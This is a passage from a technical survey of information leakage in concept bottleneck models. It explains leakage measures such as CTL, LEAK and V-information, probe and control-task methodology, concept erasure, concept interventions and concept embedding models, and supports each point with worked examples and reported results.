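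The two groups also disagree about which problem is worse. Barbiero and colleagues argue that leakage about the label can be useful if the list of concepts is incomplete and the leakage is well controlled, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable because it harms alignment. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage about the label the main cause of uninterpretable concepts. They think leakage between concepts is usually secondary and may even help a model, since a second copy of a concept can compensate when the first is wrong. These positions are partly compatible, because a backup copy of "stage" inside "grade" can improve predictions while making "grade" harder to interpret.

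In practice, the two are hard to measure separately. When the encoder for "is a square" also recorded the position, which is only one extra bit, both CTL and ICL increased. A high CTL therefore doesn't show whether the extra information came from another named concept or from something missing from the list of concepts. One way to find out is to condition on all the annotated concepts. If the annotations are correct, any information about the label that remains can't have come from a named concept.

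### Adding concepts one at a time

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* introduces the LEAK score, which uses the accuracy of trained classifiers instead of mutual information. The score is designed so that no one has to decide by hand which concepts are irrelevant. The paper argues that without such a decision, comparing the learned concepts with random guessing would risk overestimating leakage.

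1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their annotated values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the annotated value of the first concept only, and another to predict it from the learned value.
3. Record how much higher the second classifier's F1 score is. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds.)
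4. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on up to all k.
5. Set negative gaps to zero, average the gaps, and divide by the average amount by which the annotated concepts fall short of a perfect F1 of 1.

As a formula,

LEAK = Σ max(gap, 0) / Σ (1 − F1 with annotated concepts)

where both sums run over the k steps. This invented example has three concepts.

| Concepts used | F1, annotated | F1, learned | Positive gap | Room for improvement |
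|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| first two | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| all three | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The LEAK score is 0.40, so the learned concepts provide 40% of the possible improvement over the annotated ones. With all three concepts, the learned values are worse than the annotated ones, so a test that used only the full list would have found no leakage.

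The paper tested the score on artificial concepts whose leakage was known. The label depended on four of the 16 true concepts.

| Learned concepts | LEAK |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.02 |
| True concepts plus random noise | 0.001 |
| The label plus a lot of noise | 0.58 |
| The label plus less noise | 0.96 |
| Weighted mixtures of all 16 true concepts | 0.58 to 0.60 |

The true concepts determine the label, so the mixtures contain no information about it that the true concepts lack, and the conditional information for the full list would be zero. LEAK is high because each mixture includes some of the four relevant concepts, so even the first few learned values help predict the label. The score therefore covers both kinds of leakage without distinguishing them.

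LEAK also has the weakness of every measure based on subtraction. It would be zero for the encoder that outputs position instead of shape, because position predicts as much of the label as shape does. Its classifiers are linear, so they can miss information that a more flexible head would use. The paper warns that a model that predicts labels poorly will tend to have small or negative gaps and thus a low score.

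### Concepts from foundation models

Human annotations are expensive, so some recent models get their concept labels from vision-language models, large networks trained on images and text together. The paper used LEAK to compare four such models with an ordinary bottleneck model trained on human annotations. In all five, the encoder was either trained before the head or fixed, and all five used the same concepts within each data set.

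The three data sets were images of computer-drawn objects with 42 concepts, labelled by whether they contain a red pill; celebrity photographs with 39 concepts, labelled by gender; and the familiar bird photographs. The table gives the LEAK score, followed in brackets by the model's own F1 for the label, as reported in the 2025 preprint.

| Source of the concepts | Drawn objects | Celebrities | Birds |
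|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 0.18 (0.99) | 0.41 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.69) |
| Yes-or-no answers from LLaVA, a chat model that accepts images | 0.14 (0.54) | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.02 (0.66) |
| Similarity of image and concept name according to CLIP, used directly | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.42 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.27) |
| An encoder trained to reproduce CLIP's similarities | 0.64 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.99) | 0.01 (0.68) |
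| Detections by Grounding DINO, a model that finds named objects | 0.06 (0.52) | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.02 (0.60) |

The results on the drawn objects are the clearest warning against judging a model only by its label predictions. The encoder trained on CLIP's similarities predicted the label almost as well as the model with human annotations, but its concepts were far less accurate and its LEAK score was more than three times as high.

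The low scores are harder to interpret. With Grounding DINO, the drawn objects had a LEAK score of only 0.06, but the label predictions were also poor. The model that used CLIP directly on the birds had a score of 0.01 and an F1 of 0.27. These concepts may contain too little information about the label to exceed the baseline. Across the 25 bird models, LEAK and label F1 had a rank correlation of 0.97. The paper takes this as evidence that leaked information improves label predictions. But the correlation could also arise because a model that predicts the label badly can hardly get a high LEAK score, which fits the paper's own warning about inaccurate models.

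For the celebrity photographs, the individual gaps revealed a difference between two models with almost the same score, the one with human annotations (0.41) and the one that used CLIP directly (0.42). A few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald", were responsible for most of the leakage in the model with human annotations, while every concept leaked a little in the one that used CLIP directly. When the classifiers used the full list of concepts, all five models also predicted gender better than the annotated concepts did. Since the baseline then included every named concept, the paper attributes the remaining advantage to details outside the list, such as text in the photograph.

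The score of 0.99 for LLaVA's answers deserves some caution. The formula implies that the classifiers trained on these concepts had an average F1 of at least 0.99, even though many used only a few concepts, while the model's own head reached only 0.95 with all 39. The paper also describes the prompts as having a slot for the image's class. If the prompts included the person's gender, LLaVA's answers about other features could have depended on it, which is one way information about gender could have entered every concept.

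LEAK was not correlated with OIS or with disentanglement across the 75 trained models, although those two measures were strongly correlated with concept accuracy. The model with human annotations had the best OIS on every data set, but it had the highest LEAK score on the bird data set. Accurate concepts with few unwanted links to one another can still reveal too much about the label.

The preprint concluded that poorer annotations lead to more leakage, depending on the data set. The 2026 journal version keeps that sentence but adds that the results show no direct correlation between annotation quality and leakage, which fits the table better. Grounding DINO's annotations had a precision of 97% for birds, where its LEAK score was low, and 56% for celebrities, where its score was high. But its precision was lowest for the drawn objects, at 18%, and there it had the lowest LEAK score of the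 five models.

These comparisons were possible only because people had already annotated the three data sets. Developers use foundation models mainly when no such annotations exist, so they have no baseline for CTL, LEAK or conditional information. They would have to annotate at least a sample of images by hand to find out whether the concepts leak.

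## Estimating the gap from data

The leakage gap Λ compares two best possible predictors, but an experimenter with a limited number of images can only approximate them. The estimate can therefore be too low or too high, and can even be negative, although Λ never is.

### The procedure

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* fits one model on the input and another on an empty input, then compares their log-likelihoods on new data. A leakage test can use this method as its core but needs some further steps.

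1. Freeze the encoder and record its concept values for every image. If the encoder is random, record several draws per image and average the predictions over them.
2. Choose a label that depends only on excluded factors, such as a sprite's position, and balance the images so that the label frequencies are the same for every setting of the intended factors. With drawn images, this means setting the position independently of shape and size. With photographs, it may mean discarding some images or testing separately within groups that share the same annotated concepts.
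3. Split the images into a training, a validation and a test set. Keep all images of the same person, patient or object in one set.
4. Fit predictors from several families to the training set, for example a linear classifier, decision trees and a small neural network. Use the validation set to choose their settings, correct their confidence and select the best one.
5. Compute each predictor's average log-likelihood on the test set.
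6. Subtract the score, on the same test set, of a predictor that always gives each label its frequency in the training set.
7. Shuffle the labels and repeat steps 4 to 6 several times, to see what gaps the procedure produces when there is nothing to find.
8. Report the gap for every family with an interval, along with the entropy of the label, which is the most the gap could be.

Keeping all of a person's photographs in one set prevents the predictor from recognizing someone and remembering their label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities this way, and chooses between predictors on validation data. Choosing the predictor family with the highest test score would bias the estimate upward, because that score partly reflects luck on the test images.

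The interval shows whether the test set was large enough. Suppose a yes-or-no concept matches an evenly split label in 70% of cases, so that Λ is 0.082 nats. With 1,000 test images, the 95% interval extends about 0.024 nats to either side of the estimate. With 100 images it extends 0.076, almost as much as the gap itself. For more complicated predictors, an experimenter can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the old one, with replacement, and recomputes the gap. When He and colleagues did this, they resampled by person or patient rather than by image, because images of the same person are not independent. Their intervals don't include variation from retraining the predictors.

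Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires no resampling, for a predictor fitted and scored on the same N examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error of the estimate is at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

where B is a limit on the size of the log-probabilities and R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise. The bound shrinks with more data and grows with a more flexible family, but it is too loose to replace an interval. If the predictors' probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, B is 4.6. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.23 nats, nearly three times the gap in the 70% example.

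### Errors in both directions

For an encoder without randomness, the estimate on new images is on average

Λ − (loss of the fitted predictor) + (loss of the fitted baseline)

where each loss is the amount by which a predictor falls short of the best one of its kind. The baseline's loss is tiny, because label frequencies are easy to estimate. With two labels and 1,000 training images it is about 0.0005 nats. The predictor's loss can be large, so a held-out estimate is usually too low.

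Scoring on the training images instead makes the gap look too large. Soft concepts have many decimal places, so almost every image has its own list of values, and a flexible predictor can memorize which label goes with which list. It then gets every training label right, and the apparent gap is the label's full entropy even if the concepts are clean. The error is smaller for simple predictors. With 50 clean concepts and 1,000 training images, a linear classifier's average gap is about 0.025 nats on those images and about −0.025 on new ones.

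Negative estimates most often come from overconfidence. In the 70% example, the best predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to the label that matches the concept. The table shows what happens with other probabilities.

| Probability for the matching label | Accuracy | Estimated gap in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.061 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.082 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.054 |
| 0.9 | 70% | −0.071 |
| 0.95 | 70% | −0.241 |

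All five predictors make the same guesses, but the last two are so confident that they score worse than a predictor with no input. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* found the same pattern in language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the training data, the estimated information was at its lowest for all four models, while their test accuracy was only slightly below its peak.

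Temperature scaling corrects this kind of error by dividing the predictor's scores, before the softmax, by a single number chosen on the validation set. Dividing by about 3.5 turns the 0.95 back into 0.7 and restores the full gap of 0.082 nats without changing any guess.

A negative estimate can also come from chance in a small test set, or from a difference between the distributions of the training and test images. It doesn't mean that the concepts contain "negative information" or that they are free of leakage. For example, the overconfident predictor in the last row has an estimated gap of −0.241 for a concept that leaks.

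Replacing negative estimates with zero makes an average over many concepts or runs too high, because it removes errors in only one direction. The score Marconato and colleagues used for GlanceNets, 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|, has a similar problem, since an accuracy of 45% counts as much as one of 55%. If the concepts leaked nothing, the score would still average about 8% with 100 test images. With 10,000 images the average would be below 1%, so the bias doesn't matter for large leaks such as the 80% on dSprites.

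Some estimators avoid fitting a classifier. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* places a small bell curve on each observed concept value, sums the curves to estimate how common each value is overall and within each label, and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two estimates. This works for a single concept, but Xu and colleagues point out that such direct estimators of mutual information don't scale well to long lists of concepts. For those, a fitted predictor is usually the practical choice.

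### When two families disagree

Since no one can search all possible predictors, every estimate depends on a family of them. Xu and colleagues make this dependence part of the definition. For a family V, the predictive V-information from the concepts to the label is

I_V(M→Y) = max over q in V of E[log q(y∣m)] − max over r in V of E[log r(y)]

This is Λ with both predictors restricted to V. It equals the mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V is smaller but can still represent the label frequencies, it cannot exceed the mutual information, so a gap found with any such family is evidence of at least that much information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that it can be far below the mutual information when a representation encodes the label in a very nonlinear form.

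For example, suppose all sprites have the same size and the label is whether a sprite is in the center of the image or near an edge. The encoder's value for "size" varies with horizontal position.

| Position | Share of sprites | Learned "size" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge | 25% | 0.3 | edge |
| Center | 50% | 0.5 | center |
| Right edge | 25% | 0.7 | edge |

A decision tree with two cuts, at 0.4 and 0.6, predicts the label perfectly, so its gap is 0.693 nats. A linear classifier has a gap of zero because its probability for "edge" can only rise or only fall as the value increases, so any gain at one edge is cancelled by a loss at the other.

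Processing can also create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Subtracting 0.5 from each value and squaring the result gives 0 for the center and 0.04 for both edges. The usable information for a linear classifier that receives the squared value can then get arbitrarily close to 0.693 nats.

Concept erasure removes a chosen property from a network's internal values. Researchers who study it call a representation guarded against a property if no predictor in a family beats the best constant prediction, which means the gap within that family is zero. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines guardedness as V-information below a small threshold ε. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) considers the limiting case in which the mutual information itself is zero, so no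 predictor of any kind can beat the best constant prediction.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that guardedness against linear predictors holds exactly when the representation has the same average for every value of the property. The sprites meet this condition, since the average "size" is 0.5 both in the center and at the edges. The proof covers convex losses, such as the negative log-likelihood, but not accuracy. A single cut at 0.6 still classifies 75% of the sprites correctly, because it gets only the left edge wrong.

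The paper introduces a method, also called LEACE, that makes these averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible. He and colleagues applied it to the outputs of four image networks and then tried to recover the celebrities' erased attributes. The table gives the average AUC over 85 pairs of attributes, with ranges across the four networks.

| Predictor | Images used for scoring | AUC |
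|---|---|---|
| Linear | the ones used to fit the erasure | 0.5 |
| Linear | new images | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network | new images | 0.863 to 0.903 |

An experimenter who ran only the linear test would conclude that little or nothing remained, but a small network could still recover most attributes quite reliably. The linear score on the training images was 0.5 by construction, because LEACE had equalized the averages on them. This is an exception to the rule that training data exaggerate leakage.

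A linear test can miss leakage even when the model's label head is linear, as Ravfogel and colleagues show with a counterexample. Their points form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, and the protected property depends on the quadrant. If diagonally opposite clusters share a value, a linear classifier can predict the property no better than a constant can. A linear head with four labels can still identify the quadrant, because the softmax compares four scores, and its predicted label then reveals the property. They also prove that, for a simplified class of models, this can't happen with only two labels. The counterexample doesn't show whether a particular head uses leaked information.

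### Control tasks

A flexible predictor finds more information, but its success may depend more on what it learned in training than on how the representation is organized. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies this problem in the language model ELMo. It trains probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's internal values. For the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. A probe can get these tags right only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

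| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but far better at memorizing random ones. Shrinking it to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help, and the large network's selectivity with it was 4.1.

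Later work disputes what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for a control task is a lookup table of the tags from training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes received values from a randomly initialized model, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

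This objection is important for leakage. Suppose an experimenter gives each celebrity a random yes or no, and a predictor recovers it on new photographs of the same people from the learned values for "smiling" and "wearing glasses". Those values must identify the person, which they should not, and Λ for this label rightly counts that information. Subtracting the control score would hide a real leak. But the result doesn't show that the values reveal, say, a stranger's age. Testing on people who are absent from the training set would show whether they do.

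Shuffling labels image by image is a different control. No rule connects the shuffled labels to new images, so the held-out gap should be around zero or slightly negative. A clearly positive gap suggests an error, such as duplicate images in the training and test sets. The spread over repeated shuffles also shows how large a gap can arise by chance. He and colleagues used shuffled labels to set a margin above an AUC of 0.5. The margin was 0.023 for the celebrities but 0.079 for a set of chest x-rays in which some combinations were rare.

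If the label is correlated with the intended factors and the experimenter can't balance the images, shuffling within groups helps. In the earlier collection where 80% of the top-right sprites were squares, the experimenter would shuffle the positions among the squares and, separately, among the other shapes. A perfect shape concept has a gap of 0.193 nats both before and after the shuffle, so none of the gap is attributed to leakage. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does the same with probes of language models, shuffling labels among states at the same position so that each position keeps its success rate.

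The x-rays show why leakage should be measured within groups of patients who share a diagnosis. He and colleagues used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment, from image representations, then tested whether the representations still revealed it. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a predictor using these representations still reached an AUC of 0.771. Comparing AUCs across all patients hides this leakage, because the diagnosis of a collapsed lung alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886, while a predictor using the representations reached only 0.804.

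### Tests with adjustable leakage

An estimator is easier to trust if it responds correctly to leakage added on purpose. Makonnen and colleagues built artificial data to test this for their measure, which estimates how much information about the label learned concepts add to annotated ones.

Each example starts as a list of 500 or 2,500 random numbers. The first b numbers determine the probabilities of the annotated concepts. A formula, rather than a trained encoder, produces the learned concepts by mixing those b numbers with the remaining ones, which supply the leak. The label, one of five classes, depends on both the annotated concepts and the leak. Raising b leaves fewer numbers for the leak, so the estimate should fall. A second setting, l, withholds some of the remaining numbers for finer control, but it was kept at zero.

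They tried 30 values of b with 500, 2,000 or 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts and two noise levels, averaging five runs for each setting. The estimate fell as b rose in nearly every configuration. It was steadier with more examples and less noise, and followed the expected trend more closely with 2,500 input numbers than with 500. The estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts and fell more consistently with 200.

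Makonnen and colleagues suggest that a small bottleneck creates more potential for leakage. Overfitting could also explain the difference. With 200 concepts, the informed classifier receives 400 inputs (the learned and annotated values together), and in the smallest data sets it had only 350 training examples. Overfitting would lower its held-out score and therefore the estimate.

They compared three kinds of classifier, all with temperature scaling and mostly default settings.

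- XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, was the most stable. It showed the clearest downward trend and rarely gave negative estimates, though it fluctuated somewhat with high noise and many concepts.
- A neural network with one hidden layer worked reasonably well with low noise but became erratic in harder settings.
- A random forest, which averages many separately built trees, often gave negative estimates and barely responded to the amount of leakage. Makonnen and colleagues blame overfitting and poor probability estimates.

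These results support XGBoost as a default for tables of concept values, but they show only that its estimates move in the right direction. The experiments did not compare the estimates with the true amount of leakage, so even a stable estimator could consistently underestimate it.

The estimate could also be too high, because this measure has a less reliable baseline than Λ. Λ's baseline uses label frequencies, which are easy to estimate, but this one requires a second classifier to predict the label from 50 or 200 annotated concepts. If that classifier is weak, the learned concepts seem to add information that the annotated ones already contain. Makonnen and colleagues suggest investigating whether a single estimator for both terms would be more consistent.

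Another test used an actual concept-based model, though still on artificial data. They jointly trained soft models using 10,000 examples and different values of λ, the weight on the concept loss. The estimated leakage fell as λ rose, as expected when training puts more emphasis on the concepts. They call this experiment preliminary, and none of their tests used real images.

Results from other leakage measures can also be weakly supported. *Measuring What Matters* reports CTL scores of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for a model with longer concept vectors and 0.108 for a probabilistic one, each from a single training run. Without repeated runs or intervals, the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

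## What the gap is good for as a diagnostic

A positive leakage gap supports a short argument.

1. If the learned concepts carried only their intended meaning, they could not predict an excluded label better than the label frequencies do.
2. These learned concepts do predict it better.
3. Therefore, they carry something beyond their intended meaning.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and both premises are hard to reject in the digit test. The first is true by design because "is a 4" and "is a 5" are false for every image. The second is hard to doubt when accuracy is 69% on an evenly split label. In the rounding experiment by Lockhart and colleagues, hard concepts brought the accuracy down to 50.5%, which would be hard to explain if the extra accuracy had come from a scoring mistake.

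### Where the argument can fail

The first premise is false if the label is not really excluded. Suppose an experimenter tests concepts for shape and size with the label "touches the edge of the image". This label depends on size as well as position, because a large sprite touches the edge from more positions than a small one. If both sizes are equally common, and 30% of the large sprites and 10% of the small ones touch the edge, a perfect size concept has a gap of 0.032 nats.

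The first premise also fails if a confounder links the label to an intended factor. Suppose the x-rays come from two hospitals, and the label is which hospital's machine took the picture. Bone spurs have no effect on the machine, but if one hospital treats more severe cases, a perfect "bone spurs" concept will help predict the hospital.

The same check can reveal both problems. The experimenter gives the annotated concepts to the same kind of predictor. If it also predicts the label better than guessing from the label frequencies, the first premise is false for these data. The check is weaker when the annotations are coarser than the intended meaning, for example when annotators recorded only whether bone spurs were present but the concept should track their size.

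The second premise depends on how the gap is estimated. Scoring a flexible predictor on its own training images can produce a gap even when the concepts are clean. A predictor that is too weak threatens the argument less, because it makes the gap look smaller than it is.

### What accuracy misses

Leakage can raise label accuracy without changing concept accuracy, so a leaky model may look better than a clean one. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with indistinguishable concept and label accuracy. They used an intervention score to measure how well each model predicts labels from the annotated concepts. The score is the accuracy of a new head trained on those concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own head when it receives the same concepts. A score of zero means that the two heads are equally accurate.

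| Data set | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

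TabularToy is based on the earlier data with three random numbers, where the label is whether at least two are positive. 3dshapes consists of drawn objects in a colored room, with 12 possible labels. A new head can learn the 3dshapes labels perfectly from the annotated concepts, but the last model in the table drops from 100% accuracy to about 33% when given the correct value of every concept.

The concepts in these data are meant to determine the label, so the gap Λ doesn't apply, but its substitutes, CTL and ICL, do. CTL measures extra information about the label, and ICL measures extra information that concepts share with each other. Together they showed that the second model in each pair leaks more.

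### Which concept, what information and why

The gap is one number for all the concepts together, so it doesn't identify which ones leak. Scores for single concepts help, although they can miss information that several concepts carry only in combination. In the dSprites pair, the concept for horizontal position leaked about equally in both models, while other concepts leaked more in one than in the other. Anyone about to correct a concept's value would want to know how much that concept leaks, since correcting a leaky concept is riskier.

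The gap also doesn't show what the extra information is. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, a model uses a basketball team's name in a photograph to recognize a man, and it stores the name in the concept "young". A test with gender as the label could detect that "young" contains extra information. But the result could be the same if the concept recorded beards, so identifying the team name as the source would require further tests, such as painting over the text.

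A researcher also can't tell from the gap why the encoder leaks, because joint training, a missing concept and unfamiliar images can all produce the same value. To tell these causes apart, they have to change one and measure the gap again.

The experimenter fits a new predictor to the concepts, and this predictor may use information that the model's own head does not. Concept interventions test the head itself.

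### How a correct value leads to a wrong label

Suppose again that an encoder gives "fur" 0.97 on every cat and 0.91 on every dog. A head can separate the two with the score 100 × (fur − 0.94), where a positive score favors "cat".

| Value of "fur" | Score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (a cat) | 3 | 95% |
| 0.91 (a dog) | −3 | 5% |
| 1 (either animal, after a correction) | 6 | 99.8% |

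When someone looks at a photograph of a dog, sees fur, and correctly sets the fur concept to exactly 1, they erase the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, which was all the head used to recognize dogs. The head then classifies the dog as a cat with near certainty.

Parisini and colleagues describe how this could happen in medicine. A model recommends cancer treatments from local biopsies, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may learn to encode signs of metastases in its value for grade. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to grade.

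Parisini and colleagues argue that poor performance under interventions always indicates leakage, but that good performance doesn't rule it out. The second claim is right, as the fur example shows. After the correction, the model's accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, but a new head trained on the annotated concept would also reach only 50%, because every animal has fur. The intervention score is therefore zero, even though the model depends entirely on leaked information.

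The first half is too strong, because a gap can appear without leakage. Suppose the label is 1 if either of two concepts is true. The encoder gives the first concept a value m₁ of 0.6 when it is true and 0.4 when it is false, and gives the second a value m₂ of exactly 1 or 0. The head predicts 1 if 5m₁ + m₂ is greater than 2.5, which is right in all four cases. If someone replaces the encoder's values with the true ones, the sum falls from 3 to 1 when only the second concept is true, and the prediction becomes wrong. The encoder's values contained no information beyond the true concepts, but its values for the first concept were on a different scale from the true ones.

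### Do leakage scores predict the effect of corrections?

Parisini and colleagues trained models on eight data sets. Six were synthetic: two versions each of TabularToy, dSprites and 3dshapes, one with unrelated or weakly related concepts and the other with strongly related concepts. The other two were the bird photographs and HAM10K, a set of 6,498 close-up images of skin lesions, each annotated with 18 features and labeled benign or malignant.

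On each data set, they trained soft models and logit models with six to nine values of λ, the weight on the concept loss, and five training runs per setting, for a total of 60 to 90 models. They calculated each leakage score five times per model and correlated it with the intervention score. OIS, the older measure, tests how well each learned concept predicts the other annotated ones.

| Data set | CTL | ICL | OIS |
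|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
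| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL had a higher correlation than OIS on all eight data sets, and all of its correlations were statistically significant. ICL's correlation was slightly lower than OIS's on three data sets, and three of ICL's correlations were not significant at the 5% level, although Parisini and colleagues claim that both of their scores systematically outperform OIS.

A correlation of 0.84 means CTL accounts for about 70% of the variation in the intervention score. For the skin lesions, the only medical data set, it accounts for 24%. CTL is therefore useful for choosing between candidate models, but a low value doesn't guarantee that corrections will work.

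The correlations may also reflect differences in λ, which is the main thing that varies between the models on each data set. Weak concept supervision both increases leakage and makes the head worse at handling true concepts, so a developer who knew only λ might have predicted the intervention scores fairly well. The TabularToy pair in the earlier table is better evidence, because both models had a λ of 5 and the leakage scores still distinguished them. Comparing many models with the same λ would be a stricter test.

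### Concept embedding models

In a concept embedding model (CEM), each concept has two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The encoder computes both from the image, along with a probability that the concept is present, and passes the head a mixture of the two vectors weighted by that probability. A correction sets the probability to 1 or 0, so the head receives one vector in full, but it doesn't change what that vector contains.

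In the experiments by Parisini and colleagues, each vector had 16 numbers, which leaves a lot of room for information besides a yes or no. Models whose vectors carried more information about the label also had higher label accuracy. Concept accuracy wasn't correlated with either. This fits an earlier result on the bird photographs, where removing up to 90% of the annotated concepts had almost no effect on a CEM's label accuracy.

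In ordinary bottleneck models, stronger concept supervision generally reduces leakage. In CEMs, it made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the other concepts. The probabilities meanwhile showed less leakage, so someone who checked only those would have thought leakage was disappearing. The measure for the vectors doesn't subtract what the annotated concepts reveal about each other, so part of the increase may reflect real relationships between concepts.

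Parisini and colleagues also found that training a CEM to respond to corrections can cause leakage. Developers often replace some of the model's probabilities with the true values during training so that it responds better to corrections later. The vector that a correct value selects can then become more informative about the label than the other vector. This "alignment leakage" appeared on TabularToy and the bird dataset, but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or the skin lesion dataset. Such a model can improve under correction because each correction gives the head more leaked information. Some CEMs with severe leakage had an intervention score of zero, so the score is not a usable test for leakage in CEMs.

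### Corrections on noisy images

A correction leaves a CEM's vectors intact, so leaked information survives it. This can help on familiar images, which is part of the case for tolerating leakage, but Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that it can do harm on unfamiliar ones. They trained models on clean photographs, added random specks to the test images, and corrected the concepts in random order. A person can still recognize a wing pattern through the specks, so corrections ought to help.

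In the ordinary bottleneck model, accuracy was the same for noisy and clean images once every concept was corrected, because each correction sets the concept to a fixed value and nothing from the noisy image remains. The CEM stayed much less accurate on noisy images even with every concept corrected, because its vectors still came from the noisy image and the head had not learned to handle vectors like these. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

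So leaked information can undermine a correction in two opposite ways. In an ordinary model, the correction removes leaked information that the head needs, while in a CEM it keeps leaked information that noise has corrupted. A leakage score computed on clean test images cannot detect the second problem. The evidence for poisoning also comes mainly from comparing designs, so it is unclear whether a CEM with a higher leakage score would be affected more.

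Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept two vectors that are the same for every image and adds a part that depends on the image. It multiplies this part by 1 minus the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability. The factor is 0.92 for a probability of 0.99 and zero for 0.5. Noisy images make the concept predictions less certain, so MixCEM adds less of the image-dependent part.

After corrections on noisy images, MixCEM was usually at least as accurate as a predictor given only the corrected concepts. Other models with such extra channels were often less accurate than that predictor. Noise still greatly reduced MixCEM's accuracy. On the bird dataset with only a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM and the CEM both classified about 74.5% of clean images correctly, but with 5% of the pixels corrupted and no corrections, they classified only 29.7% and 24.1% correctly, respectively.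 If noise makes a concept unrecognizable, the expert can't correct it, so MixCEM may also fail to block the poisoning.

### Random concepts

Another check replaces the named concepts with meaningless ones. Mahinpei and colleagues had already classified digits with 92.4% accuracy from 100 random cuts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general result for models that take the output of a finished image network, a list of d numbers, and compute each concept as a weighted sum of them. They choose those weights at random and ask how closely a linear head on k random concepts can match a linear classifier that uses the d numbers directly. The expected squared error is at most

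V × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and zero otherwise

where V is the largest variance of the network's output in any direction and ‖w‖² is the sum of the classifier's squared weights.

The error disappears because, with enough random mixtures, a linear head can completely undo the mixing. For example, with d = 2, suppose the network outputs a and b, and the two random concepts are 2a + b and a − b. Their sum is 3a, so the head can recover a, and from that b.

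High label accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a long list of concepts means anything. The theorem shows how much information a wide bottleneck can carry. Srivastava and colleagues present it as proof of serious leakage in bottleneck models, but it doesn't show what a trained encoder puts into its concepts, and it doesn't cover rounded values.

The VLG-CBM paper's solution is to limit how many concepts the head may use for each label. The table gives label accuracy with an average of five concepts per label. LF-CBM is an earlier model that gets its concept values from CLIP, while VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO's detections.

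| Images and network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday categories), CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

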